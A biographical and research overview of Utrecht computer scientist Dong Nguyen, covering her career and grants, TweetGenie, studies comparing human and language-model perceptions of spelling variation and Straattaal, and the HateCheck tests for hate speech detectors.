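# Dong Nguyen: career and research in computational sociolinguistics

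## Career, grants and collaborators

Dong Nguyen is a computer scientist at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, and one of several researchers who publish under that name. She works in natural language processing (NLP), the development and study of computer systems that analyse or produce human language. Her research is mainly on language variation, where the same content can take several forms, such as "working" and "workin". The two spellings mean the same thing literally but differ in social meaning, which is what a form suggests about its user or the situation, such as youth or informality.

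Sociolinguists have studied how language use relates to social groups, identities and situations for decades, but computational text analysis was slower to take up the subject. Around the end of Nguyen's doctorate, the dominant approach to social media text still treated language as a means of conveying information, according to the biography in Bayes Centre's *Research fellows* (2024). Nguyen set out to model two uses of language that this approach left out, constructing identities and maintaining relationships. Nguyen's research question has hardly changed since. Utrecht University's *Dr. Dong Nguyen*, a profile for the Utrecht Young Academy, gives it as "How can we develop NLP systems that model the social aspects of language?"

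Computational sociolinguistics uses computational methods to study language and society, and uses sociolinguistics to improve those methods. Utrecht University, Nguyen's employer, credits her with an important role in establishing the area, and she was first author of the 57-page survey of it published in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2016.

### Training and the Twente doctorate

Nguyen took a master's degree at the Language Technologies Institute of Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and a PhD at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Before and during the PhD, she interned at Google, Microsoft Research and Facebook, in the USA, the UK and Ireland. Nguyen told Roersen in *What’s happening on social media?* that in her Google job interview she had to write a program to solve a problem and think aloud while the interviewers watched. She got the place and helped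 to limit spam in web search results.

In the interview, Nguyen also gave an early version of an argument that recurs in much of her later work. She told Roersen that models for mining text already existed, but most were based on news articles and did not suit social media, where people make typos, write slang or dialect and mix languages within one post. She wanted models that could learn to handle such language, partly so that social scientists could use them, for example linguists studying dialects or researchers in a Twente project on whether cancer campaigns on Twitter had any effect. She said, "I'm interested in patterns, not in individuals," although the best-known product of those years, the online program TweetGenie, guessed the age and gender of individual Twitter users from their posts.

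Nguyen did her PhD at both the Human Media Interaction group at Twente and the Meertens Institute in Amsterdam, which studies language and culture in the Netherlands. At Meertens she met people who could put her models to use. The publications in Meertens Institute's *Nguyen, Msc. D. (Dong)* (2016) give an idea of who contributed what. Theo Meder, who contributed the folklore, was first author of an article on automatically classifying and enriching the entries of the Dutch Folktale Database, and of another on talk of the apocalypse on Twitter. Dolf Trieschnigg co-authored the folktale article, the TweetGenie paper and a study, with the linguist Leonie Cornips, of how a Twitter user's audience relates to the use of minority languages.

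Nguyen's doctoral thesis, *Text as social and cultural data* (2017), is half computational sociolinguistics and half computational folkloristics, the study of folklore with large datasets and computational methods. Its subtitle, "a computational perspective on variation in text", fits both halves, since folktales vary in how they are told and words in how they are spelled. The University of Twente awarded the doctorate cum laude on 10 March 2017; the supervisors were Antal van den Bosch and Franciska de Jong. University staff highlighted the predictions of age and gender and the geographical variation in language found in the tweets.

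De Jong supervised Nguyen and also co-wrote the survey mentioned above, *Computational Sociolinguistics* (Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2016). The other two co-authors were A. Seza Doğruöz, a linguist who works on multilingual speakers, and Carolyn P. Rosé, who works at the Carnegie Mellon institute where Nguyen had been a master's student.

The thesis won the Overijssel PhD Award 2017, an annual prize of €5,000 from the province of Overijssel for an excellent dissertation at Twente. According to Nesvarova (2017), in *Overijssel PhD Award 2017 goes to Dong Nguyen*, the jury praised its originality, independence and writing, and the exceptional amount of work in it. Nguyen guessed that crossing so many disciplines had helped. She had received the university's media award in 2013, after newspapers and broadcasters around the world covered the research.

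### The Turing fellowship

Before she finished her PhD, Nguyen won a fellowship from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. According to Utrecht University's *Utrecht researchers win first KNAW Early Career Awards*, the fellowship allowed three to five years of independent research, with a formal affiliation at the University of Edinburgh, and she used a little over two of those years.

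Nguyen (2017) prepared a tutorial on the new area of computational sociolinguistics for a computational social science conference in Cologne in July 2017, where the audience might be unfamiliar with computational linguistics. The tutorial included a part on multilingual communication and a discussion of biased data and research ethics. It also discussed how NLP can support the theory building and explanation that social scientists usually want from it, given that a good prediction may not explain anything.

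Nguyen's British collaborations continued after the fellowship, and most of the joint papers appeared after the move to Utrecht, according to the dates in Utrecht University's *Dr. D.P. (Dong) Nguyen*. With Maria Liakata, an NLP researcher, Nguyen worked on the core problem of deciding whether two texts mean the same thing, and later on summarising the opinions in a set of short social media posts. The work with Bertie Vidgen, Rebekah Tromble and Helen Margetts dealt with online abuse. Vidgen led a 2019 paper with Tromble and Margetts on the difficulties of detecting abusive content and a 2021 paper that introduced a dataset of abuse annotated in context. Vidgen and Margetts also worked on HateCheck, a set of tests for programs that detect hate speech. A smaller group of papers with Scott Hale and Barbara McGillivray covers change over time, including how the meaning of emoji changed between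 2012 and 2018.

*How We Do Things With Words* (2020), which Nguyen wrote with Liakata, Tromble and four others, is the widest of these collaborations. Its subtitle, "Analyzing Text as Social and Cultural Data", draws on the title of Nguyen's thesis.

### Utrecht: rank and grants

Nguyen has worked at Utrecht since May 2019, first as a tenure-track assistant professor and now as an associate professor. AthNLP's *Speakers*, the 2026 programme of a summer school in Athens, gives the higher rank, but the university's own website has one profile with each. The university's news service still called Nguyen an "assistant professor" in October 2024, so the promotion most likely came after that.

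Nguyen received two awards in the first year. One was a Veni grant from the Dutch Research Council (NWO), awarded in June 2019, which pays researchers who have recently obtained their doctorate to develop their own ideas for three years. The maximum was €250,000, and NWO funded 166 of 1,151 admissible proposals, or 14%, according to Utrecht University's *Promising young researchers receive Veni grant to further develop their data-driven research*. The project was titled "What do u mean? Socially intelligent language processing", and the "u" is an example of the spelling variation it was about. It aimed to develop techniques for computers to learn the social aspects of language, both to improve language technology and to study social phenomena in new ways.

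The second was the Early Career Award of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), which Utrecht University's *KNAW Early Career Award* dates to 5 November 2019. The academy was giving this prize for the first time. It consists of €15,000 and a work of art, and goes to at most twelve researchers a year who show the potential to develop original ideas further. At the time, Nguyen was also working with a political scientist on a long-term project about fake news in online news items. On 14 May 2020, Nguyen gave an invited talk at the text analysis conference COMPTEXT, which Utrecht University's *Keynote* classes as international.

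In 2020 Nguyen's work moved from analysing online conversation towards trying to improve it. "The future is now: how language use bridges generations online" is a project in NWO's Digital Society programme, dated 2020–2025 on its own site, BridginG. It is based on the premise that problems such as climate change require generations to align their interests, but online discussions between them sometimes escalate. The team combines computational analysis of large amounts of online data with laboratory and field experiments, and uses the results to develop interventions for citizens, journalists and organisations. The experiments matter because observational data alone can show that certain wording accompanies quarrels, but not that it causes them. Nguyen leads the project with Tijs van den Broek of VU Amsterdam. The other members listed on BridginG's *Who are we?* page come from the two leaders'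 universities and from EMMA, a consultancy that works with government and citizens.

In September 2024, the European Research Council (ERC) awarded Nguyen the largest grant, a Starting Grant of €1.5 million, six times the maximum of a Veni. It funds DataDivers, a five-year project from 2025 to 2029 on data diversity. Data diversity is how much the items in a dataset vary along a stated dimension, such as topic, style or dialect. According to the European Union's CORDIS record, *Exploring the fairness of natural language processing models*, the project aims to measure that diversity, find out how it affects the behaviour of NLP models, and use it to make them fairer and more robust.

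### The NLP and Society Lab

Utrecht University's NLP group started in 2018, a year before Nguyen arrived. The university's research themes include natural language generation, led by Kees van Deemter and Albert Gatt, and NLP and society, led by Nguyen. The NLP and society theme is also a lab, with its own PhD students and others whom Nguyen co-advises with colleagues elsewhere. It studies practical questions, such as whether early signals in an online conversation predict if it will go well, which stereotypes models learn, how to measure whether a model is fair, and whether a model can understand gender-neutral pronouns.

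An earlier membership list of the NLP and Society Lab includes three jointly supervised students. One worked in Limerick with the psychologist Michael Quayle. Another, Elize Herrewijnen, had Floris Bex and Jelte Mense as co-advisers and studied how a program that classifies texts can give a faithful explanation of its decisions. The third student's co-advisers were Massimo Poesio and Antal van den Bosch, who had supervised Nguyen's thesis.

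Two groups of collaborators shaped the lab's early research, and the first came from linguistics. In 2020, Nguyen and Jack Grieve examined whether word embeddings capture spelling variation. An embedding represents a word or text as a list of numbers, with similar items close together. It was unclear whether "workin" would end up near "working" and whether the numbers would reflect the difference between the two. Laura Rosseel joined Nguyen and Grieve for a 2021 paper on what NLP could learn from sociolinguists about social meaning.

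The other group came from social science methodology, where researchers have long had to defend their measuring instruments. Daniel Oberski and the PhD student Qixiang Fang, who worked in Utrecht's department of Methodology and Statistics, brought the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. In 2022 they and Nguyen applied it to embeddings of survey questions. Yupei Du studied reliability, the degree to which a measure gives consistent results when repeated or slightly changed. Du, Fang and Nguyen tested the reliability of scores for gender bias in word embeddings in 2021, and in 2023 Du and Nguyen studied the instability of fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller, more specific dataset.

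Du later worked with Song and colleagues on *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025), which examined how to choose a small but useful part of a training set. The paper is listed as an output of DataDivers, the ERC project. As a PhD student in the lab, Anna Wegmann worked on the NWO project about generations and on linguistic style, including how to represent style in numbers without simply picking up a text's topic. She then joined DataDivers as a postdoc. Cantao Su is one of the project's PhD students, and Menan Velayuthan was due to start as another in autumn 2025.

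Esther Ploeger joined the lab as a postdoc in January 2026, bringing experience the project needed. Her doctorate at Aalborg University was on differences between languages, and she was joint first author of a 2024 paper which found that NLP researchers who claimed "typological diversity" for their selection of languages had no set definition of it. She now works on diversity within a single language. She and Nguyen had already written a paper together in 2025, which argued that the field needs to measure data diversity better and more broadly.

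### Public views on AI

Nguyen has been a member of the Utrecht Young Academy since 2023, and her profile there contains her most direct statement about AI in general. She thinks extreme views dominate the public discussion, with people often either overhyping AI or portraying it as a threat to society. She hopes to help with "demystifying" AI and offer a more nuanced view, and she connects this with teaching, since her audiences include government professionals as well as students. She has no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI, pausing its development or regulating it.

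Although Nguyen wants less drama, she does not play down present harm. IamExpat's *PhD position on Data Diversity for Fair and Robust NLP (DataDivers project)*, an advertisement for a post on her project, describes the rise of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. It adds that NLP models encode society's biases and work less well for some demographic groups than for others, and so "can and do cause real harm". In Utrecht University's *ERC Starting Grant awarded for UU research into data diversity*, Nguyen said that when a model learns stereotypes or fails at particular tasks, the reason is often the training data, and that a smaller, carefully chosen dataset sometimes trains a model better than a vast one. She drew a comparison with someone who learns a language only from news articles or sports reports and ends up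 with a limited vocabulary. She had made a similar complaint about news-trained models as a PhD student.

Nguyen said in the same article that the field moves so fast that she tries to find research questions that will still be relevant in the long term. One of them is what sociolinguists should do now that LLMs exist. In *Collaborative Growth* (2025), an article from the Veni project, Nguyen answers that they can use the models in their own research and also have a crucial part in developing them. Engineers tend to see language variation as an obstacle to robust models. In the announcement of a lecture in Hamburg, *Social Perceptions of Language Variation* (2024), Nguyen called it an opportunity too, because a model that distinguishes between two spellings has some information about the social situation in which people use them.

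## Judging writers from their language

Since 2013 Nguyen has studied what can be learned about writers from their texts and what readers assume about them. In her early work she could check guesses against the actual age and gender of Twitter users. Her later studies are about the assumptions themselves, so there are no correct answers to check against.

### Guessing age and gender on Twitter

TweetGenie went online on 13 May 2013. A visitor entered a public Dutch Twitter account, and the program estimated the user's age and gender from the 200 most recent tweets. It gave each word and each pair of adjacent words a weight, based on users whose age and gender the researchers knew, and added up the weights. Visitors requested 87,818 predictions in the first week. Most people who got a wrong answer joked about it, including one who joked about becoming 13 years younger without plastic surgery.

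In *TweetGenie*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and Meder (2014) measured the program's accuracy on two groups of users. It predicted gender correctly for 94% of 135 users who had sent in feedback that looked correct, but for only 82% of 50 accounts drawn at random from the logs. Its average error for age was about six years in both groups. The users who sent feedback were older than Dutch Twitter users in general and more often men, so 82% is probably the fairer figure, although with 50 accounts it could easily be ten points off in either direction.

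The website also had a game in which visitors could try to beat the program. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) analyzed the guesses players made about 200 Dutch Twitter users. Annotators had looked up the users' sex and age on Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets by one user, with the names changed, and guessed that user's sex and age. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 41,989 guesses from about three months, an average of about 210 per Twitter user.

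Regular players guessed the gender correctly 71% of the time and were off on age by 5.8 years, on average. An automatic system did about as well on the same small number of tweets, with 69% and 6.1 years. Pooled guesses were more accurate, as the majority of players were right about gender for 84% of the users and the average of their age guesses was 4.8 years off.

That left 32 users whom the majority got wrong, and the automatic system was also wrong about 21 of them. One user was a 16-year-old boy whose tweets contained hearts and "loveyou", and 77% of 181 players took him for a girl. He talked mostly with female friends on Twitter and may have adapted his style to theirs. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that between 10.5% and 16% of Dutch Twitter users do not write as the crowd expects for their sex, and they doubted that any system using language alone could do much better. In their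 view, people perform gender in their writing, some more than others, and a program trained on two fixed categories learns stereotypes of how each sex writes.

Players underestimated the ages of users from their late twenties onwards, and the gap grew with age. The researchers suggested that people between about 30 and 55 use the most standard language because of pressure at work, so a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old write much alike. More than half of the 200 users were under 20, so the average error of 4.8 years makes the task look easier than it is for adults.

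The 16% figure counts every wrong majority equally, including close votes such as the one on a 40-year-old woman whom 46% of players recognised as a woman. Her tweets, including one about the Dutch cabinet falling, gave few clues either way, which is different from writing like a man. Players also saw both what people wrote about and how they wrote it, so the game could not separate topic from style. A 15-year-old girl whom 96% identified correctly used hearts and stretched-out words, but she also wrote about spending time with her girlfriends. Nguyen ran an experiment that separated style from topic a decade later.

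### What NLP should change

In their 2016 survey of computational sociolinguistics, Nguyen and colleagues generalized the lesson of the game to a point about agency, the freedom speakers have to choose among forms. Women may use certain features more often than men on average, but any woman can tone them down when it suits her, so the average is a poor guide to a particular text. They asked computational linguists to stop assuming that everyone uses language in the same way. Programs that label parts of speech, for example, worked better on older people's texts because developers had trained them on newspapers such as the *Wall Street Journal*. They acknowledged, however, that programs usually have the most trouble detecting a writer's age or gender in the texts where knowing it would help most.

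The survey also noted that computational linguists valued new methods and accurate predictions, while social scientists cared more about validity, meaning whether a study separates what it is studying from other possible explanations of the result. By that standard, TweetGenie could predict well without showing why its predictions worked.

In *On learning and representing social meaning in NLP*, Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve (2021) moved the discussion from who the writer is to what a linguistic form suggests. They objected to normalisation, a common practice in which a program changes spellings such as "doin" to "doing" before analysing the text. Some researchers had obtained a similar effect by training models to give misspelled words nearly the same embedding as the standard form. Both techniques make a system more robust but discard social meaning. Nguyen and her co-authors called for forms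 with different social meanings to have different representations whenever the difference matters for the task. For example, it matters in abuse detection, because whether a word is a slur can depend on who writes it to whom.

They acknowledged that this would be difficult, since social meaning depends on context. In experiments by the linguist Kathryn Campbell-Kibler, listeners who believed that a speaker was a professor found the speaker knowledgeable when they heard the pronunciation "coming". When she presented the same speaker as an experienced professional, "comin" gave listeners that impression. NLP researchers also had no dataset for testing whether a model captures such meanings. Nguyen and colleagues proposed building one by adapting the speaker evaluation method, in which people hear matched recordings and rate the speakers. They thought spelling was a good place to start, because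 a word's spelling can vary without changing its literal meaning.

### Seventy pairs of tweets

Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, carried out that plan. They wrote 70 pairs of short, neutral tweets, each pair identical except for the spelling of one word. The pairs covered seven kinds of variation, with five words for each kind and two pairs for each word. To decide what to ask, they first had 493 people write down whatever came to mind when they saw such tweets. People often mentioned formality, carefulness and age.

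In the main study, 217 British-born people each saw 21 pairs and rated both versions, for a total of 9,114 ratings. They rated formality and carefulness on a slider from 0 to 100 and typed in a number for the writer's age. They were told that the study was about language use, and the changed word was underlined. It is therefore fairly certain that they were judging the spelling, but less certain that they would have noticed it on their own.

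Unconventional spelling lowered average formality from 66.2 to 22.0, carefulness from 74.8 to 32.8, and the imagined writer's age from 33 to 22. The age guesses cannot be right or wrong, because the researchers edited the tweets.

Nguyen and Rosseel then gave the same task to 12 models, including GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and several sizes of Llama and Gemma. They kept the instructions close to those for people and had each model rate each tweet about as many times as people had. They compared the ratings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the tweets in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. When given both versions of a tweet together, as the people were, 11 of the models had correlations between 0.76 and 0.85 with the average human ratings. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, had a correlation of 0.25.

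The high figures are less impressive than they look because they partly reflect what the sentences say as well as how they are spelled. People rated the formality of "See you tomorrow" at 71.2 on average and "See you 2morrow" at 10.7, a difference of 60.5 points. "Oh how cool" averaged 50.4 and "Oh how cooool" 15.4, a difference of 35.0. "See you tomorrow" sounds more formal than "Oh how cool" to begin with. Subtracting one version's score from the other's removes much of that difference in content and leaves mostly the effect of the spelling, which was far larger for "2morrow" than for "cooool".

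On these gaps, the correlations between models and people were only 0.21 to 0.58. The raw ratings form two groups, with nearly all the conventional tweets high and nearly all the others low, so a model can get most of the order right just by recognizing which spelling is standard. Nguyen and Rosseel demonstrated this with a program that gave every unconventional tweet a random 0 or 1 and every conventional one a random 99 or 100. Its correlation with people was 0.72 on the raw ratings and -0.06 on the gaps. They also replaced the unconventional spellings with invented words, such as "miing" for "doing", and retested four of the models. The correlations on the raw ratings stayed between 0.68 and 0.80, while those on the gaps nearly disappeared. So the gap correlations in the main experiment do reflect something about the particular spellings.

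Part of the fall is noise, since a difference between two ratings contains the errors of both. Agreement among people fell as well, from 0.79 to 0.39 for formality, from 0.77 to 0.42 for carefulness and from 0.67 to 0.25 for age. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-5's 0.52 on the differences, because they compare one person with the average of the rest, while the model figures compare an average of about 20 answers with an average of about 20 people. Averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks and raises the correlation, so GPT-5's higher figure does not mean that it resembles people more than they resemble each other, and the study does not show how close to people a model could get.

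The way the researchers presented the tweets mattered more than the choice of model. When they gave the models one tweet at a time, no correlation on the differences was higher than 0.17. Nguyen and Rosseel name GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the models closest to people, but Claude leads only with single tweets. With paired tweets, which they consider the better measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 comes first on the differences and Claude sixth. Outside an experiment, "2morrow" usually appears without "tomorrow" next to it, so the paired results may overstate the models' performance. It is also unknown how people would have done with single tweets.

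Comparing the seven kinds of spelling shows where GPT-5's scores differ from people's. Each figure is the average number of points a tweet lost when it contained the unconventional spelling.

| Kind of variation | Formality: people | Formality: GPT-5 | Carefulness: people | Carefulness: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped g (workin) | 47 | 42 | 41 | 53 |
| Lengthening, as in speech (baaaad) | 47 | 38 | 32 | 55 |
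| Lengthening, in spelling only (funnnn) | 45 | 40 | 37 | 60 |
| Missing vowels (wknd) | 49 | 36 | 43 | 60 |
| Number for letters (2morrow) | 56 | 49 | 34 | 62 |
| Swapped letters (certianly) | 30 | 33 | 50 | 72 |
| Neighbouring key (shpuld) | 36 | 31 | 57 | 73 |

People and GPT-5 both treated typing errors as a sign of carelessness more than informality. But people were fairly lenient when judging how careful someone who writes "2morrow", presumably on purpose, is, while GPT-5 was not. Most of the other models also distinguished carefulness from formality less than people did.

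The models' ratings were also distributed differently from people's. Most of GPT-5's ratings for formality and carefulness were multiples of 5, and one Llama model used only multiples of 10. Some of this may be because people used a slider and the models did not. The difference in spread is harder to explain this way. For formality, the standard deviation of the ratings for a single tweet was 17.4 among people and 6.7 for GPT-5. For age, it was 8.1 years among people and 1.5 for GPT-5. Asking one model 20 times is more like asking one person 20 times than like asking 20 people. The tweets that people disagreed about most also did not reliably produce the most varied answers from the models.

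### Straattaal and the word "implicit"

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), including Nguyen and Anna Wegmann, studied how strongly people and models link Straattaal words to migrants. This is a more sensitive subject than spelling, because few people mind if others think they type carelessly. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that arose among young people in multicultural cities, with words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the languages of Moroccan families. For example, the word for money is "doekoe" in Straattaal and "geld" in Standard Dutch.

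People may not want to admit to such a link, so the study used the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which measures how quickly participants sort words and names. These appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts them with two keys. In one part of the test, Straattaal words share a key with names such as Mohamed and Samira, and Standard Dutch words share the other key with names such as Martijn and Laura. Another part reverses the pairing. Someone who links Straattaal with migration will be faster with the first pairing. Each participant gets a D-score from -2 to 2, which is roughly the difference in average speed between the two pairings divided by the spread of that person's response times. The average for 83 people was 0.99, a strong association.

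The same people also rated both varieties openly on sliders. They placed Straattaal 45 points further towards "with migration background" than Standard Dutch, and rated it as younger, more male, lower in social class and 44 points more negative. Those who said they used Straattaal rated it more favourably overall, but associated it with migration about as strongly as the others did. Only 20 users could be counted, because 21 participants had changed their answer about whether they spoke it by the end of the experiment.

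Models have no meaningful reaction times, so seven of them instead took a word association test that Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues based on the IAT. The model gets two names and a list of words and assigns each word to one of the names. A score of 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype, 0 that there is no preference and -1 that every choice goes against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 0.80 and Qwen3-30B only 0.05, with the other four between 0.41 and 0.67. These scores are not comparable with the 0.99 for people, which is based on speed rather than choices and comes from a scale with a different range.

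The results only partly support the abstract's claim that the association is stronger in larger and newer models. Claude and GPT-5.1 scored highest, but Oldenhof and colleagues report no consistent pattern by size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.48, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.41, and Qwen3-30B, which is larger than both, scored close to zero. With seven models from five companies, the effect of size cannot be separated from the effects of training data and other differences. The researchers suggest that the top models may know Straattaal better. But when they counted only the words that a model could explain correctly, the scores fell slightly, which does not support that explanation.

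On the open ratings, five of the seven models showed a gap of 34 to 50 points for migration background, close to the human gap of 45. Gemma 3 12B showed almost no gap, and Qwen3-30B showed a reversed one. On average, the models rated Straattaal less negatively than people did, but that average includes prompts telling them to answer as a Straattaal user, and with those prompts they rated Straattaal more favorably than Standard Dutch. As with spelling, the models agreed with people less on the gaps between varieties, where correlations ranged from -0.54 to 0.71, than on the ratings of each variety, where they ranged from 0.37 to 0.94.

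In psychology, an attitude is implicit if it comes from automatic processing and explicit if it comes from deliberation. Researchers who study language models often use "implicit" for anything they find by asking indirectly. To check whether the two uses coincide, the Straattaal team gave 40 people the same word association test it had given the models. Their average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests the participant assigned every word to the stereotypical name. The participants had probably noticed what the lists were about and followed a rule, which is deliberate. If the test does not capture automatic associations in people, there is little reason to think it does so in models.

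In people, the IAT and the open ratings of migration background were only weakly correlated (0.19), as one would expect if they measure partly different things. In models, the indirect test and the open ratings correlated at 0.58, even when the prompt did not name the varieties or groups. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is across individuals and the second across models and instructions. Still, a model answers both kinds of question with the same parameters, and nobody has shown that it has separate automatic and deliberate routes. For models, then, "implicit attitude" currently means only an association found by indirect questioning. Oldenhof and colleagues say much the same in their discussion, but keep the term for consistency with earlier work. They add that models which reason step by step before answering might differ, and they ran theirs with as little reasoning as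 possible.

### Can models stand in for people?

The spelling study supports Nguyen's argument in *Collaborative Growth* that sociolinguists have a role in developing LLMs. Without the difference score, which sociolinguists routinely use, a correlation of 0.8 would have looked like success. Sociolinguists can also help decide how a model should behave. A linguist who studies prejudice may want a model that reproduces it, but Nguyen and Rosseel point out that it may be undesirable for a model to treat unconventional spelling as careless, even if people do.

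The advantage of LLMs is speed. A researcher can test hundreds of words on a model in an afternoon, whereas testing 70 pairs of tweets required 217 paid participants. Nguyen and Rosseel suggest using models to find possible social meanings that nobody has studied yet, or to test the design of an experiment before running it.

One objection is that researchers will rely on the model and not go on to study people. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry about this in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* Using posts from Reddit and YouTube, they found that models adapted their style to social class only slightly, often produced a caricature and were better at imitating people of higher status. They question whether such models are valid for survey experiments. Their study tested how models write, not how they judge writers,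 and a model could be bad at one and good at the other. But GPT-5's harsh judgment of "2morrow" also looks like a caricature, and its narrow range of answers would hide the disagreement between people that sociolinguists want to explain.

Nguyen and Rosseel reject the idea that their correlations justify replacing participants with models, and they want researchers to confirm any pattern from a model in an experiment with people. They also prefer to say that a model "encodes" social meanings rather than "perceives" them, since it learned them from text and not from living among other people. Oldenhof and colleagues likewise see models as a possible complement to human data and warn of a false sense of understanding. This position is sensible, but it depends on someone funding the human experiment afterwards. Researchers will be most tempted to skip that experiment for small languages and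 little-studied varieties, where participants are hard to find and where Nguyen and Rosseel expect that models may agree with people less than they do in English.

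## Testing hate speech detectors, bias scores and benchmarks

In the spelling study, a model could score well just by recognising standard spelling. Nguyen and her co-authors have looked for other cases in NLP where a good score may not reflect what it is supposed to measure.

### From a concept to a number

*How We Do Things With Words* (Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues, 2020) follows a research project from a social concept to a measurement. Its main example is a study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues of the discussion site Reddit. In June 2015 Reddit banned several communities under new rules against harassment, and the researchers wanted to know whether the bans reduced hate speech elsewhere on the site.

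Hate speech has many definitions, so the researchers took theirs from a statement by the European Court of Human Rights. They then collected posts from two of the banned forums and from similar forums that Reddit had left open. They worked hard to find good matches, because comparing the banned forums with unrelated ones would mostly have revealed differences that had nothing to do with hate. A program listed the words typical of the banned forums, and the researchers deleted those that did not fit the definition. These included the forums' names, as well as "IQ" and "welfare", which are common in hate speech but have many other uses. They counted the remaining words and found that hate speech on Reddit fell after the bans.

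Each step limits the conclusions that the result supports. Reddit's writers are disproportionately young white men, and nearly all the posts were in English, so the finding may not hold for other people or languages. Nguyen and colleagues also ask whether the method distinguishes hate speech from discussion of it, and whether people found new ways to express hate. If they did, the count could fall while the amount of hate speech stayed the same.

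Comparing a program's output with human labels does not settle such questions. Where a concept has no objectively right answer, Nguyen and colleagues consider accuracy better evidence of reliability than of validity. A program can match the labels for the wrong reason. In one set of tweets labeled by experts, one of the strongest signs of sexism was the name of an Australian television show, because people posted sexist comments about the contestants. The labels can also be biased. In another study, annotators were more likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, but less likely to do so when the researchers asked them to consider the writer's dialect and race. A program that perfectly matched the labels given without that instruction would share their bias. Nguyen and colleagues recommend taking texts from the whole range of a program's scores and checking by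 hand whether the scores fit the chosen definition. They say NLP researchers rarely do this.

### HateCheck

Developers usually evaluate a hate speech detector by holding back part of a dataset and counting how many of those texts it labels correctly. Any gaps in the dataset will also be in the part they hold back. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, including Nguyen, 2020) instead uses short sentences written for the purpose and sorted into 29 tests, each for one ability. It defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it.

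The team began with 59 candidate abilities, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to condemn it, so two of the tests cover such replies, known as counter speech. The team left out anything that requires images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, as well as jokes and other cases where people disagree about the right answer. In the final set, 18 tests contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble them.

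The researchers made most of the 3,901 cases from 460 templates, filling in slurs or the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and disabled people. Five trained annotators labelled each case. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed that case and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 cases.

They tested two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and two copies of the language model BERT. They had fine-tuned each copy on a different collection of labelled tweets, one by Davidson and colleagues and the other by Founta and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of cases each system labelled correctly in some of the tests.

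| Test | Correct label | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion ("I hate immigrants") | hateful | 140 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | not hateful | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Neutral mention of a group ("I live with two Muslims") | not hateful | 126 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
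| Counter speech that quotes hate | not hateful | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Spaces added between letters | hateful | 173 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| All 29 tests | | 3,728 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

Perspective was the best of the four overall, but it got only 5 of the 133 negated sentences right. "No Muslim deserves to die" contains the name of a group and the words "deserves to die", and Perspective apparently gave too little weight to the "no". These sentences make up less than 4% of the cases, so labelling them all correctly would only have raised its overall accuracy to 80%. About 69% of the cases are hateful, so a program that called everything hateful would have beaten both BERT models on overall accuracy. SiftNinja did well on negated hate because it hardly ever flagged anything, and it caught only 9% of the hateful cases.

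Many of the sentences differed only in the group they named, so the researchers could also compare accuracy across groups. The BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets was right in 35% of the cases about women and in 69% to 74% of the same cases about other groups. The one trained on Founta's tweets was least accurate in the cases about disabled people, at 37%. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from the training data.

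A failed test is evidence of a weakness but doesn't show its cause. Röttger and colleagues warn that a pass shows only the absence of a particular weakness, not a general strength. The number of cases also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since the 133 negated sentences are probably 19 templates, each filled in with seven groups. A developer could train a detector on similar sentences, as Röttger and colleagues suggest for fixing weak spots, and the detector might then pass without handling negation any better elsewhere. The researchers want developers to use HateCheck alongside tests on real posts. Unlike the 2021 dataset of abuse in context, HateCheck cannot test whether a detector understands a conversation.

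The researchers tested the commercial products in December 2020 and January 2021, so the scores are out of date, but others have continued to use and extend the tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted them to ten languages and dropped those for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates for three LLMs without fine-tuning, averaged over different definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 got 37% of the negated sentences wrong and Flan-T5 22%, compared with 96% for Perspective in 2020. But the newer models did hardly any better on counter speech that quotes hate, the problem the interviewees had complained about. Llama-3 got 94% of these cases wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%, compared with 84% for Perspective.

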